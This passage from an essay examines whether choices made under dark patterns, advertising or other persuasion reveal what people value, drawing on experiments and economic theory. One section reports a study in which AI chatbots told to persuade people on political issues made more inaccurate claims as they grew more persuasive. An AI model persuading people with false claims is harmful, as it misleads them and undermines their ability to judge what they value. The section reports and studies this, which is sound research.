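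None of these explanations supports treating acceptance as willingness to pay $8.99 a month, but they differ on whether accepting was a mistake. Someone who wanted six free months and remembered to cancel got what she wanted. An experiment that charged people from the first day would distinguish her from people who gave in to the pressure. Even then, a drop in acceptance at higher prices would show only that people considered the price, since pressure can also work better when giving in is cheap.

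### Comparing choices with stated values

Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law automatically prohibit any dark pattern that more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral design. Their rule assumes that someone can already tell a dark pattern from a helpful design. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues object that earlier research, including experiments on cookie notices, inferred that a design was manipulative from how effective it was. They also wanted to test whether the design led people to make worse choices by their own standards.

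The researchers tested 7,430 people in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Participants first stated what data protection was worth to them, on a scale from nothing to "5 euros or more". Later they chose between two otherwise identical entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but sold their data to third parties. The researchers set each person's discount €2.50 below the value that person had stated, so taking it contradicted the earlier answer. A consistent choice earned ten points, worth €5, and an inconsistent one earned one point.

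In *Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, Bogliacino and colleagues explain why such a contradiction is costly. Suppose a participant says data protection is worth €4 to her but gives it up for a discount of €1.50. If she then buys it back for €4, she has the package she started with and is €2.50 poorer.

The control group saw plain descriptions of both packages. The others saw one of three dark patterns, all favouring the package that involved selling their data. One hid the data terms until people clicked on three dots. Another added a message telling people not to waste time looking for something to watch and promising suggestions they would love. The last combined that message with a picture matched to the person's gender and personality, such as a group of friends for an extrovert.

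The researchers also varied how carefully people chose. They paid some participants to write an explanation of their choice and made others lose money for each second they took. The first group took 144 seconds on average and the second 24.

| Share choosing against their stated value | Paid to explain | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain design | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Added by hidden terms | 12.3 points | 5.8 points |
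| Added by emotional message | 6.0 points | 4.2 points (not significant) |
| Added by message and tailored picture | 9.8 points | 5.5 points |

Tailoring the picture did not add significantly to the message's effect. Paying people to explain themselves did not protect them from being influenced, but this does not settle whether people can resist a tactic they recognise.

Participants under time pressure made more choices that were inconsistent with their stated values, even with the plain design. Dark patterns raised this group's rate of inconsistent choices by less than they did for unhurried participants, but it still reached 50.9%, about the 50% expected from choosing at random.

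Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that dark patterns had a smaller effect under time pressure because hurrying had already caused mistakes in the people the patterns would otherwise have misled. Later they cite the smaller effect as evidence that dark patterns do not work by exploiting impulsiveness. The first argument weakens the second, because if time pressure had already led impulsive people to make mistakes, we would expect dark patterns to have a smaller additional effect even if they did exploit impulsiveness.

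After seeing a dark pattern and choosing a package, some participants saw a screen that summarised their choice and asked them to confirm or change it. Among those paid to explain their choice, inconsistency was 47.3% without this screen and 46.6% with it. The screen made no significant difference for any of the dark patterns, with or without time pressure. Neither did a version disclosing that the company had used personal data to tailor the offer. The estimates are imprecise, so the screen could have reduced inconsistency by several percentage points. Even so, the fact that a person clicked "confirm" gave little reason to think she had chosen in line with her values.

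### When the researchers assign the values

In a second experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues told 409 people in Italy how much each feature of a package was worth to them. Participants earned the difference between the package's value and its price, so everyone earned more by choosing the package with data protection.

With a plain design, 36 of 99 people chose the cheaper, less private package. When the designers hid the data terms of both packages behind dots, 79 of 100 did. Unless they clicked on the dots, these people saw two similar packages and took the cheaper one, so most of them were probably not deciding that privacy mattered less than a discount.

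This experiment measures how often people accept something they do not prefer. Suppose a fifth of customers prefer the cheaper package and all of them choose it. If everyone else behaves like the participants, a person who chooses it has about a 41% chance of preferring it under the plain design and about a 24% chance when the terms are hidden. When the terms are hidden, then, seeing someone choose the package barely raises the estimate above the initial 20%.

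The researchers also built two versions of an emotional design with a coloured button and a tag saying "Selected for you!" When the design promoted the package without data protection, 55 of 103 people chose that package, compared with 22 of 107 when it promoted data protection. Both versions changed behaviour by a similar amount, but the first led to more mistakes than the plain design and the second to fewer. A test that measured only effectiveness would have flagged both. The second version did not significantly raise people's earnings, perhaps because it mainly prevented mistakes that cost little.

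But a helpful push does not necessarily make choices better evidence of what people value. The coloured button might have steered people towards data protection just as well if that protection had been worth nothing to them. The researchers could tell that these choices were good because they had assigned the values themselves, but an observer who saw only the clicks could not have known this.

The test also compares averages, so a design can pass it while misleading some people. Bogliacino and colleagues describe a market in which most customers would benefit from a new discounted offer but stay with their old one out of habit. Making the new offer the default would correct more mistakes than it caused, so the design would pass, even though some customers would end up with an offer they did not want.

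### Noise or a change of mind?

Two objections apply to the experiment with stated values. People may have given a careless first answer, in which case contradicting it was not a mistake, or they may have changed their minds.

Noise must explain some of the results, because more than a third of people contradicted themselves on a plain screen. The final instruction may have added to the noise. It told people to select the package they preferred and didn't remind them that their payment depended on their earlier answer. Bogliacino and colleagues reply that noise should affect randomly assigned groups equally, so it cannot explain why dark patterns raised the rate of contradictions. They also found that everyone could recall the answer they were asked to repeat with an error of at most €1, much less than the €2.50 gap.

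This is a good defence of the claim that the designs had an effect, but it does not show that every additional inconsistent choice was a mistake. If someone carelessly said data protection was worth €4 to her when it was worth €1, then, ignoring the payments, she would be better off giving it up for a €1.50 discount. If a dark pattern led her to do so, the test would still count her choice as a failure.

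A further experiment, with 120 people from a Paris laboratory's participant pool, gives some idea of how noisy people's choices are. Participants chose between gambles for real money and later faced some of the same choices again. With a plain design, they contradicted themselves about 46% of the time when the two gambles were almost equally attractive to them and 33% of the time when the difference was larger. This pattern would be expected if people were unsure which gamble they preferred when the two were close.

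People's choices also became more consistent with their first answers as they practised. Under the plain design, inconsistency fell from 41% in the first eight rounds to 33% in the last eight. When a coloured button and the words "I want to choose this" promoted the option they had earlier rejected, it fell only from 44% to 41%. If the first answers had been noise, people would have had no reason to move closer to them. The promotion seems to have limited that improvement, though the sample was small.

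Bogliacino and colleagues argue that dark patterns usually change how people reach a choice without trying to persuade them about the feature at stake. This is convincing for the hidden terms, since three dots contain no argument about privacy. It is less convincing for the emotional message, which promised personalised suggestions and so gave people a possible reason to share their data. Some may have decided that the exchange was worthwhile. The payments still depended on people's original answers, which discouraged such changes of mind but could not prevent them.

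Assigning values to participants largely removes both problems. Participants could not misstate a value that the researchers had given them, and changing their minds about privacy would not change what they earned. About 36% still chose the worse package on a plain screen, and the dark patterns had larger effects than before. But the values were not the participants' own. The experiment shows that design can make people fail at a goal they have just been given and are being paid to pursue. It cannot show how often people who accept a real offer are acting against what they care about, because that also depends on how many people wanted the offer in the first place.

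## When does successful persuasion reveal a value the person already had?

Successful persuasion reveals an existing value when it works only on people who hold that value. Suppose a company advertises a child's car seat by explaining that it protects children better in side crashes. This gives someone who doesn't care whether children get hurt no reason to buy the seat. If the explanation leads a parent to buy it, her purchase is good evidence that she cares about children's safety, even though she would not have bought it without the advert.

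The strongest case for trusting persuaded choices is that an argument must appeal to something the listener already cares about, whereas hiding the decline button works on people whatever they value. People who lack the value an argument appeals to have little reason to respond to it. A response can therefore have a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more likely from someone who holds the value than from someone who doesn't.

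The observer may still learn little, because nearly all parents care about their children's safety. If 98% do, and they are thirty times as likely as the rest to buy the seat, a purchase raises the probability that a parent cares from 98% to 99.9%. It would be more useful to know how much the buyer would give up for extra safety, and whether this seat provides it. She may also have bought the seat because the advert made her feel guilty.

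### Advertising as information

Some adverts plainly help people get what they already want, by telling them what a product does and what it costs. In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson argued that adverts without such facts can also inform people. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, describes three ways in which this could happen:

- Efficient firms gain most from extra customers, and they also tend to offer lower prices or better quality. Heavy advertising is therefore a sign of a good deal.
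- Firms aim their adverts at the people who would value the product most, so an advert helps to match products with buyers.
- Adverts remind people of products they have tried, which is worth more to a firm whose customers were satisfied.

Nelson expected these indirect signals to matter most for goods that people can judge only by using them. He found that firms did advertise such goods more heavily, though he acknowledged that his classification of goods was somewhat arbitrary. Another economist, Richard Schmalensee, objected that if poor products are cheaper to make, their sellers may gain more from each extra customer, so heavy advertising could be a sign of low quality.

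Nelson's argument holds even if buyers do not think carefully. If people buy what they see advertised, the firms with the best deals still gain most from advertising, and these buyers end up with good products. But their purchases would show almost nothing about what they value, since they would have bought whatever firms advertised most. A response to persuasion can therefore serve someone's interests without being evidence of her values.

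Targeting can make a purchase stronger or weaker evidence that the buyer values the product. Buyers are more likely to value it if the firm shows the advert mainly to people who would value the product, and less likely if it targets people who find it hard to refuse. Nelson's theory shows that advertising can work through existing wants, but not that a particular advert did.

### Advertising as part of the product

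Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, defend persuaded choices differently, by treating an advert as something people consume along with the product. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares the advert and the product to films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's utility is U(A, X, Y), where A is the amount of advertising, X the amount of the advertised product and Y everything else. They assume that more advertising raises the benefit of an additional unit of the product, but the function U, which represents the person's tastes, stays the same. When an advert makes a pair of shoes feel more glamorous, the buyer gets more glamour, which she already valued.

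The same assumption covers adverts that make people unhappy. Quiggin (2006) points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that an advert can raise demand just as well by making people discontented with what they own. Becker and Murphy accept this, and argue that many television and radio adverts lower viewers' utility by causing anxiety, envy or guilt, and that broadcasters compensate viewers with programmes.

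An invented example shows what a purchase reveals in such a case. The table gives a person's utility in dollars, before she pays for the shoes.

| | Without the shoes | With the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| No advert | 0 | 60 |
| After the advert | −40 | 50 |

The advert raises the most she would pay from $60 to $90, because going without the shoes now feels much worse. If they cost $75, she buys them and ends up at −25. That is better than the −40 of seeing the advert and not buying, but worse than the zero she would have had without the advert. Her tastes have not changed and she has made no mistake. Her purchase shows only that, once she has seen the advert, she prefers having the shoes to going without them.

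Economists who saw advertising as persuasion would describe her purchase differently. According to Bagwell, Dorothea Braithwaite argued in 1928 that a buyer's true preferences are those she had before the advert. By that standard, the woman paid $75 for shoes worth $60 to her. Becker and Murphy instead count the advert's effect as part of what the product is worth. Choosing between these standards is again the problem of choosing a neutral push.

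Observed purchases are unlikely to settle this dispute, because the predictions of Becker and Murphy's theory often depend on assumptions about utility that nobody can observe. They support the theory with a study in which people paid more attention to adverts for a car after buying it. This fits the idea that the car made the adverts more enjoyable, but the buyers may also have wanted reassurance that they had chosen well. The theory shows that an advert can increase demand without changing tastes or causing a mistake, but it doesn't show that the buyer is better off for having seen the advert.

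### Wants created by those who satisfy them

A more radical objection is that sellers create the wants they satisfy. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines demons that fill a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons arrive on their own, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he cultivated them, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

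Galbraith thought rich economies were like the second case. He argued that people want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and that firms advertise to create desires for what they make. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that satisfying such wants cannot justify the production that created them. If he was right, economists could no longer assume that a society producing more is better off.

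In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that most wants have social origins. He thought people probably have innate desires only for food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else. But he denied that being learned makes a want unimportant. A taste for Jane Austen isn't worthless just because nobody would long for novels if none had been written, or because schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature.

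Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine its importance. Galbraith also claimed that wants that advertising can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man never needs to be told he needs food. This argument is weak, because someone with an undiagnosed illness may urgently need a treatment she first hears about in an advert.

Galbraith's objection is stronger when it concerns evidence. If a company creates a desire for its product, it cannot cite the resulting sales as proof that it was meeting a need that existed beforehand. Hayek's example of literature doesn't answer this, because the case for teaching literature does not rest on how many pupils ask for more of it. (Whether a person's later approval could justify creating a want is a further question.)

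Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what people want, because rivals and neighbours influence them too, though he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could. Competition probably does make some choices more informative. If two equally persuasive car companies advertise to the same person, their efforts may roughly cancel out, so her choice between them is some evidence of which car suits her. But both companies encourage her to buy a car, so her decision to buy one is weaker evidence that owning a car suits her. On a cancellation page, only one company is trying to persuade her, so no rival's persuasion offsets its influence.

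### A test using strong and weak arguments

Psychological research suggests a way to check whether a message persuaded people through their reasoning. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do this weigh the arguments. People who are uninterested, distracted or rushed rely more on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Most responses involve both arguments and cues.

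In an experiment they published with Rachel Goldman in 1981, students heard a proposal for a new exam that would begin either soon enough to affect them or in ten years. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and the expertise of the source. Argument quality mattered more to students who might have to take the exam, and the source's expertise mattered more to the others.

An observer can use the same idea to test a persuasion attempt. She randomly gives people strong or weak arguments for the same offer and keeps everything else the same. If nobody accepts only when the arguments are weak, the backward persuasion rate, with the weak message taking the place of no message, is

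(S − W) ÷ S

where S is the acceptance rate with strong arguments and W the rate with weak ones. If these rates are 60% and 20%, two-thirds of the people who accepted after strong arguments did so because of them. If the rates are 42% and 40%, only about 5% did.

The result is relevant to values because an argument gives someone a reason to accept an offer only if it connects the offer with something she wants. If she accepts after strong arguments but would have refused after weak ones, the reasons mattered to her. If any argument would have persuaded her, we learn little from her acceptance about whether the offer fits her values.

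People who already wanted the product may also accept whichever message they see, so the test needs a third group that sees no message. Suppose 42% accept after strong arguments and 40% after weak ones. If 40% also accept with no message, most of the people who accepted were never persuaded, and their choices are as informative as choices under a neutral offer. If only 5% accept with no message, something other than the quality of the arguments led most people to accept.

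The test doesn't identify which value was involved, but the observer could find out by comparing different appeals. If an argument about safety sells the car seat and one about how easily it folds does not, safety is probably what buyers care about, provided both arguments were equally clear and believable.

The test also does not show that an argument is sound. Researchers usually choose strong arguments by checking which ones prompt favourable thoughts in people similar to the participants, so a convincing falsehood can count as strong.

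The elaboration likelihood model has held up fairly well, though the effects it predicts may be smaller than early studies suggested. It predicts that the quality of an argument will matter more to people who think harder about it. Many experiments have supported this, but in 2016 a large replication project, Many Labs 3, did not find the predicted difference between people who enjoy thinking and people who do not. Luttrell, Petty and Xu found it in 2017 with a revised procedure. Other researchers then repeated their study with 1,219 people at nine sites and found the difference again, but it was much smaller.

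Critics also complain that the model is too flexible. A speaker's expertise can serve as a cue, as an argument or as a reason to pay closer attention, so its supporters can explain many different results after seeing them. Comparing strong and weak arguments avoids this problem because it works whether or not people have two distinct ways of processing a message. It only measures how much people's responses depend on the reasons they are given.

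### What headline tests measure

Publishers run huge numbers of message tests, but these usually compare wordings rather than good and bad reasons. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website known for its clickbait. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors. The main analysis covered 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

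Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing joy or fear reduced them. Words expressing anger had no significant effect.

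*Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* reports that 7,004 experiments, or 22% of the total, may not have assigned headlines randomly, probably because of a problem with how the website stored its pages. But according to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, a check with the researchers behind six studies found that this had not materially affected any earlier findings.

Every headline in an Upworthy test led to the same story, so readers who clicked on a sadder headline did not choose a sadder story. Their clicks therefore don't show that they wanted good news in principle but bad news in practice. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, but many readers may not have chosen it for that reason, since the site promoted its stories heavily on social media.

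At least three explanations fit the extra clicks. Negative words may catch people's attention regardless of what they value. They may describe some stories more accurately, which would help interested readers find them. Or they may alert people to the kinds of wrongs they care about, much as the car-seat advert appeals to people who care about safety. Robertson and colleagues caution that their results apply to stories, not individuals, and that they cannot say how readers felt.

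People can click on things without approving of them. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* quotes Robertson on reading bad news during the Covid pandemic: "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back". This is only one person's experience, but in a click log it would have looked like a strong interest in bad news.

If adding a negative word to a headline puts nobody off, only about 2% of the clicks on the new headline depend on that word. Completely rewording a headline can matter far more. In one test, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%. If everyone who would have clicked on the weaker headline would also have clicked on the stronger one, about 77% of the stronger headline's clicks depended on its wording. This example is extreme, but it shows why the average effect of one kind of word is a poor guide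 to how far a particular click reflects interest in the story.

### Facts, true and false, from conversational AI

Headlines have little room for argument, but chatbots can give people many reasons and respond to their objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models, none newer than May 2025. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people on one of 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

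They also tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, while telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

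Giving people information was the most effective strategy, and appealing directly to their values worked less well. This seems to support Nelson's idea that persuasion can help people pursue aims they already have. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. A month after participants talked to one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

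But people may respond to the number of claims without weighing them. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that students with little at stake agreed more after hearing nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' instructions but did not compare strong claims with weak ones, so we can't tell from their results whether participants thought the facts through or were impressed by how many there were.

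Nor were the facts always true. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose:

- When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
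- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- They trained a scoring model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. Using it to choose replies made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.
- For the most persuasive combination of methods, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate. The average condition had an effect of 9.4 points, with 16.0% inaccurate.

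The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. One model was not significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information than when they told it to use facts. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more, after accounting for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. Comparing the two instructions was a weak test, though, because telling the model to make up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

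If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, an observer would have trouble learning what people value from their responses, because those responses would depend on what people were told, whether or not it was true. This problem may grow as AI becomes more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might come to surpass even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it has.

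### When the value is real and the claim is false

A choice based on a false claim can still reveal a value. Suppose the car seat costs $80 more than an ordinary one, and the advert claims it halves the risk of serious injury. In fact it reduces the risk by 5%. A parent believes the advert and buys the seat for that reason alone.

Assume that she values a reduction in the risk in proportion to its size. She was willing to pay $80 for something she thought would halve the risk, so she would pay at least $160 to remove it completely. This inference holds even if the claim was false, as long as she believed it.

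But the seat is worth buying by her own standards only if 5% of v is at least $80, so v must be at least $1,600. Her purchase doesn't show that v is that high. If v is $160, the extra protection is worth $8 to her. The advert appealed to something she really values, but she may have spent $80 on a seat that does little for it.

The same reasoning applies to political opinions. A chatbot might falsely tell someone that a health policy will shorten hospital waiting times, and she might then support the policy. She may well care about waiting times, but her support does not show that the policy would do anything she wants. If any long list of claims would have persuaded her, her support does not show that she cares about waiting times either.

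## Does it matter whether people know they are being persuaded?

When someone recognises a persuasion tactic and could easily refuse, their agreement is better evidence of what they value than agreement from someone who didn't notice the tactic. But recognising a tactic doesn't always make refusing easy, and suspicion can lead people to turn down things they would value.

Both effects can occur with the car seat, whose advert promised to halve the risk of serious injury but overstated the benefit tenfold. A parent who assumes that adverts exaggerate that much will buy the seat only if a 5% reduction in risk is worth the extra $80 to her. Her purchase therefore shows that the seat is worth its price by her own standards, which a trusting parent's purchase does not. But if the advert is honest, the same assumption may lead her to reject a seat that is worth buying. If she would pay $500 to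 remove the risk completely, the seat is worth $250 to her, but she thinks it is worth $25 and doesn't buy it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that research on persuasion had neglected what ordinary people know about persuaders and how they use that knowledge. Their model describes three kinds of knowledge that people bring to a persuasion attempt. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of someone buying a car:

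- Topic knowledge is what she knows about cars, such as typical prices and which models are reliable.
- Agent knowledge is what she believes about the seller, for example that salespeople want to make as much profit as they can.
- Persuasion knowledge is what she believes about tactics, for example that a salesperson mentions another interested customer in order to hurry her.

People who know little about a product rely more on their persuasion knowledge. This makes sense, because a car buyer who can't judge an engine may still be able to judge a sales pitch. But her decision may then depend more on how the salesperson behaved than on whether the car would suit her.

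People interpret something differently when they recognise it as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on Yelp, a review site, has no hygiene grade. One diner might put this down to a technical glitch. Another, who knows why businesses leave information out, might conclude that the restaurant has something to hide, though sometimes the cause really is a glitch.

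Friestad and Wright describe people as coping with persuasion, by which they mean pursuing their own goals, and this doesn't always involve resisting. A subscriber who has learned that companies offer discounts to departing customers might press "cancel" just to see the offer. If she then clicks "keep my plan", the company will record that the offer won her back, though she never meant to leave.

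### When people suspect a motive

People may know about a tactic but not think of it when someone uses it on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that whether people suspect a salesperson depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes a comparison between customers, who were busy with the conversation, and onlookers, who had more time to think. The salesperson flattered the customer either before a purchase, when the motive was fairly obvious, or afterwards. Both groups were suspicious of the earlier flattery. When the flattery came afterwards, customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. Busy customers were more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had brought persuasion motives to mind beforehand.

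A researcher or regulator who studies a web page at leisure is in the onlooker's position, so her spotting a tactic at once is weak evidence that customers spotted it. Asking customers about the tactic before they choose could alert them to it, and asking afterwards relies on their memory. These experiments measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, so they don't show whether suspicion changed what people bought.

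### Changing attitudes and changing choices

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Eisend and Tarrahi, reports that in most studies people with more persuasion knowledge did more to cope with persuasion and judged marketers' actions less favourably, though findings varied considerably.

Studies of sponsorship labels give more precise figures. These labels tell people that a company paid for what they are watching or reading, such as a product placement in a film or a recommendation on a blog. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 separate data sets from 61 papers. The table gives the average correlation between seeing a label and each response.

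| Response | Correlation | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 19 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | 17 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | 10 |
| Finding the message or source credible | −0.132 | 26 |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | 33 |
| Intentions, such as planning to buy | −0.023 (not significant) | 19 |

If only one of two equal-sized groups saw a label, and half of all the people liked the brand, a correlation of −0.108 would mean that about 55% of the group without the label liked it, compared with 45% of the group with it. For intentions to buy, the equivalent gap would be only about two percentage points.

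The labels therefore made people somewhat more critical but had little average effect on what they intended to do, and intentions are an imperfect guide to purchases. Perhaps hiding the sponsorship hadn't influenced people's intentions much. If so, an intention to buy is almost as informative without a label as with one. But many people may have missed the label or recognised the advertising without it. The effects on intentions also varied between studies, so a small average could hide larger effects in some cases.

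A label is a poor sign that someone understood what she was seeing, especially if she is young. Labels increased recognition of advertising among adults (0.300) but hardly at all among children and adolescents (0.019). In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, a full disclosure raised 3,136 adolescents' average score for understanding commercial intent from 2.47 to 2.59 and did not significantly change their intention to buy. Because understanding rose so little, the study was a weak test of whether understanding changes decisions.

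Recognising an advert also seems to affect people differently from understanding that it aims to persuade them. Eisend and colleagues combined the correlations in a statistical model of how labels work. In the model, recognising content as advertising improved people's memory of the brand but had no significant overall effect on how much they liked it, while understanding that it aimed to persuade them made them like the brand less. This is plausible, but the studies randomly assigned the labels, not people's understanding, so some people may have suspected a motive because they already disliked the brand.

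The research may also exaggerate how far persuasion knowledge makes people sceptical. *Priming Skepticism* points out that researchers have often brought this knowledge to mind with materials that focus on reasons for distrust, although people also know of tactics they consider trustworthy. A money-back guarantee might reasonably reassure even a shopper who knows that the shop offers it to increase sales. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) calls for more theory to explain the effects researchers have observed.

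### Trying to resist

Some critics of regulation argue that people who care enough can protect themselves from dark patterns. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* by building a realistic imitation of a video streaming site. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that more than 1,700 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, signed up to try it. While signing up, they made six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies and personalised adverts.

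The researchers told half of the participants to always choose the most private option and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some people saw plain screens, while others saw screens that preselected the less private option, made important information less prominent, required extra clicks to refuse, or repeatedly prompted them to reconsider.

Several of these dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, even when the researchers had told them to protect it and they had understood the instruction. According to UChicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive*, the goal gave people some protection, but the dark patterns remained highly effective.

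The group with a privacy goal is especially informative because, as in the confession experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. A less private choice was a mistake by the standard of their task, whatever these participants thought about privacy. A company looking only at its records would have seen people agreeing to share their data when they were trying not to.

The university's article goes further, suggesting that knowing more about dark patterns is not enough to protect people. The experiment supports this claim less strongly, because the researchers gave people a goal but did not teach them how dark patterns work. Someone trying hard to protect her privacy may not know that the "decline" option is in small grey type, and a warning about that trick might help her a good deal.

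A warning can defeat a trick that depends on people overlooking something, but it would probably do much less against repeated requests. People almost always notice when a website keeps asking them the same question, and knowing why it asks doesn't stop the requests or make refusing them less tiresome. Kugler and colleagues say they are the first to publish evidence that this kind of nagging works on its own.

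### What awareness changes about the evidence

The table extends the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 people value a product, to show how much it can matter whether people know they are being persuaded. The first two rows repeat the earlier figures and assume that nobody recognised the strong push. The other rows use invented acceptance rates to show what might happen if everyone recognised it.

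| | Valuers who accept | Others who accept | Accepters who value it | Refusers who value it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral offer | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 5% |
| Push nobody recognises | 190 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 32% | 2.4% |
| Recognised, easy to refuse | 180 of 200 | 64 of 800 | 74% | 2.6% |
| Recognised, tiring to refuse | 190 of 200 | 360 of 800 | 35% | 2.2% |
| Recognised and resented | 100 of 200 | 32 of 800 | 76% | 12% |

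When people recognise that they are being persuaded and can easily refuse, an acceptance is nearly as informative about what they value as it is under the neutral offer. When refusing is tiring, recognising the persuasion makes almost no difference. When people resent being persuaded, an acceptance is good evidence of what they value, but a refusal is worse evidence than under the neutral offer.

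Some people recognise a tactic and others don't, and the difference may be related to what they value. A subscriber who wants to leave will immediately notice that the cancel button is hard to find, but one who wants to stay may never notice because she has no reason to look for it.

Suppose the push is recognised by 30% of the people who value the product and 60% of those who don't. If refusing is easy for those who recognise it, and everyone accepts at the rates in the table, 58% of the accepters who recognised the push value the product, compared with 45% of the accepters who didn't recognise it. The gap in the table was much larger, at 74% to 32%. If an analyst kept only the choices of people who recognised the push, each "yes" would be better evidence that the person values the product, but a smaller share of the group would have valued it to begin with.

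### Agreeing out of resignation

People can understand exactly what a persuader is doing and agree anyway because refusing is too much trouble. If refusing to share data takes a minute, and someone values a minute of her time at 25 cents, agreeing may show only that keeping the data private is worth less than 25 cents to her. She might still prefer not to share it. If she expects the website to ask on every visit until she agrees, she may agree even if keeping the data private is worth more than 25 cents to her, because refusing once won't end the requests.

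Repeated requests can make agreement almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a website keeps asking visitors to share their data until they agree. Each time, 80% of the people who are happy to share say yes, and so do 10% of those who aren't. A "yes" to the first request is therefore eight times as likely from a willing person as from an unwilling one. After ten requests, almost all the willing people and about 65% of the unwilling ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰) have agreed, so a "yes" within ten requests is only about 1.5 times as likely from a willing person.

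The timing of the answer also matters. 3.2% of willing people refuse twice and agree on the third request, compared with 8.1% of unwilling people. Under these assumptions, agreeing only on the third request is evidence that the person does not want to share her data, unless she learned something useful in the meantime or had been too busy to read the earlier requests. A company that records only the final answer loses this evidence.

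### Refusing because of the persuader

A refusal can also be misleading. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose. A woman who cares about famine relief might refuse a fundraiser who blocks her path but donate from home that evening, and the fundraiser would record only the refusal.

Pressure may lead some people to accept an offer and others to refuse it. If, out of every hundred people, a new design persuades ten to accept and puts off ten who would have accepted, the acceptance rate stays the same even though the design has changed a fifth of the decisions.

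A person may also refuse because she distrusts the persuader and doubts what she has been told. A parent who doesn't believe the car-seat advert might change her mind if an independent laboratory confirmed its claim. If she refused because a salesperson was pressing her, the laboratory's report would probably matter less to her than being left to choose on her own.

Research on sponsorship labels suggests that people may also hold concealment against a brand. Eisend and colleagues found that labels shown after the content had a correlation of −0.348 with liking the brand, compared with −0.048 for other labels. Late labels improved people's understanding of the persuasive intent hardly any more than other labels did (0.278 compared with 0.254, with only five results for late labels). This gives little support to the researchers' explanation, which was that late labels would do more harm by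 activating more persuasion knowledge. It seems more likely that people felt deceived when they found out afterwards. If so, their lower opinion of the brand partly reflects how the company had treated them, and is weaker evidence of whether they would value its product.

People can also carry their distrust from one persuader to another. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how a bad experience with one message may lead people to believe that all advertising is untruthful. Someone who believes this may refuse an honest offer for a product she would value because of what other advertisers have done.

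## Can preferences be recovered from choices made under influence?

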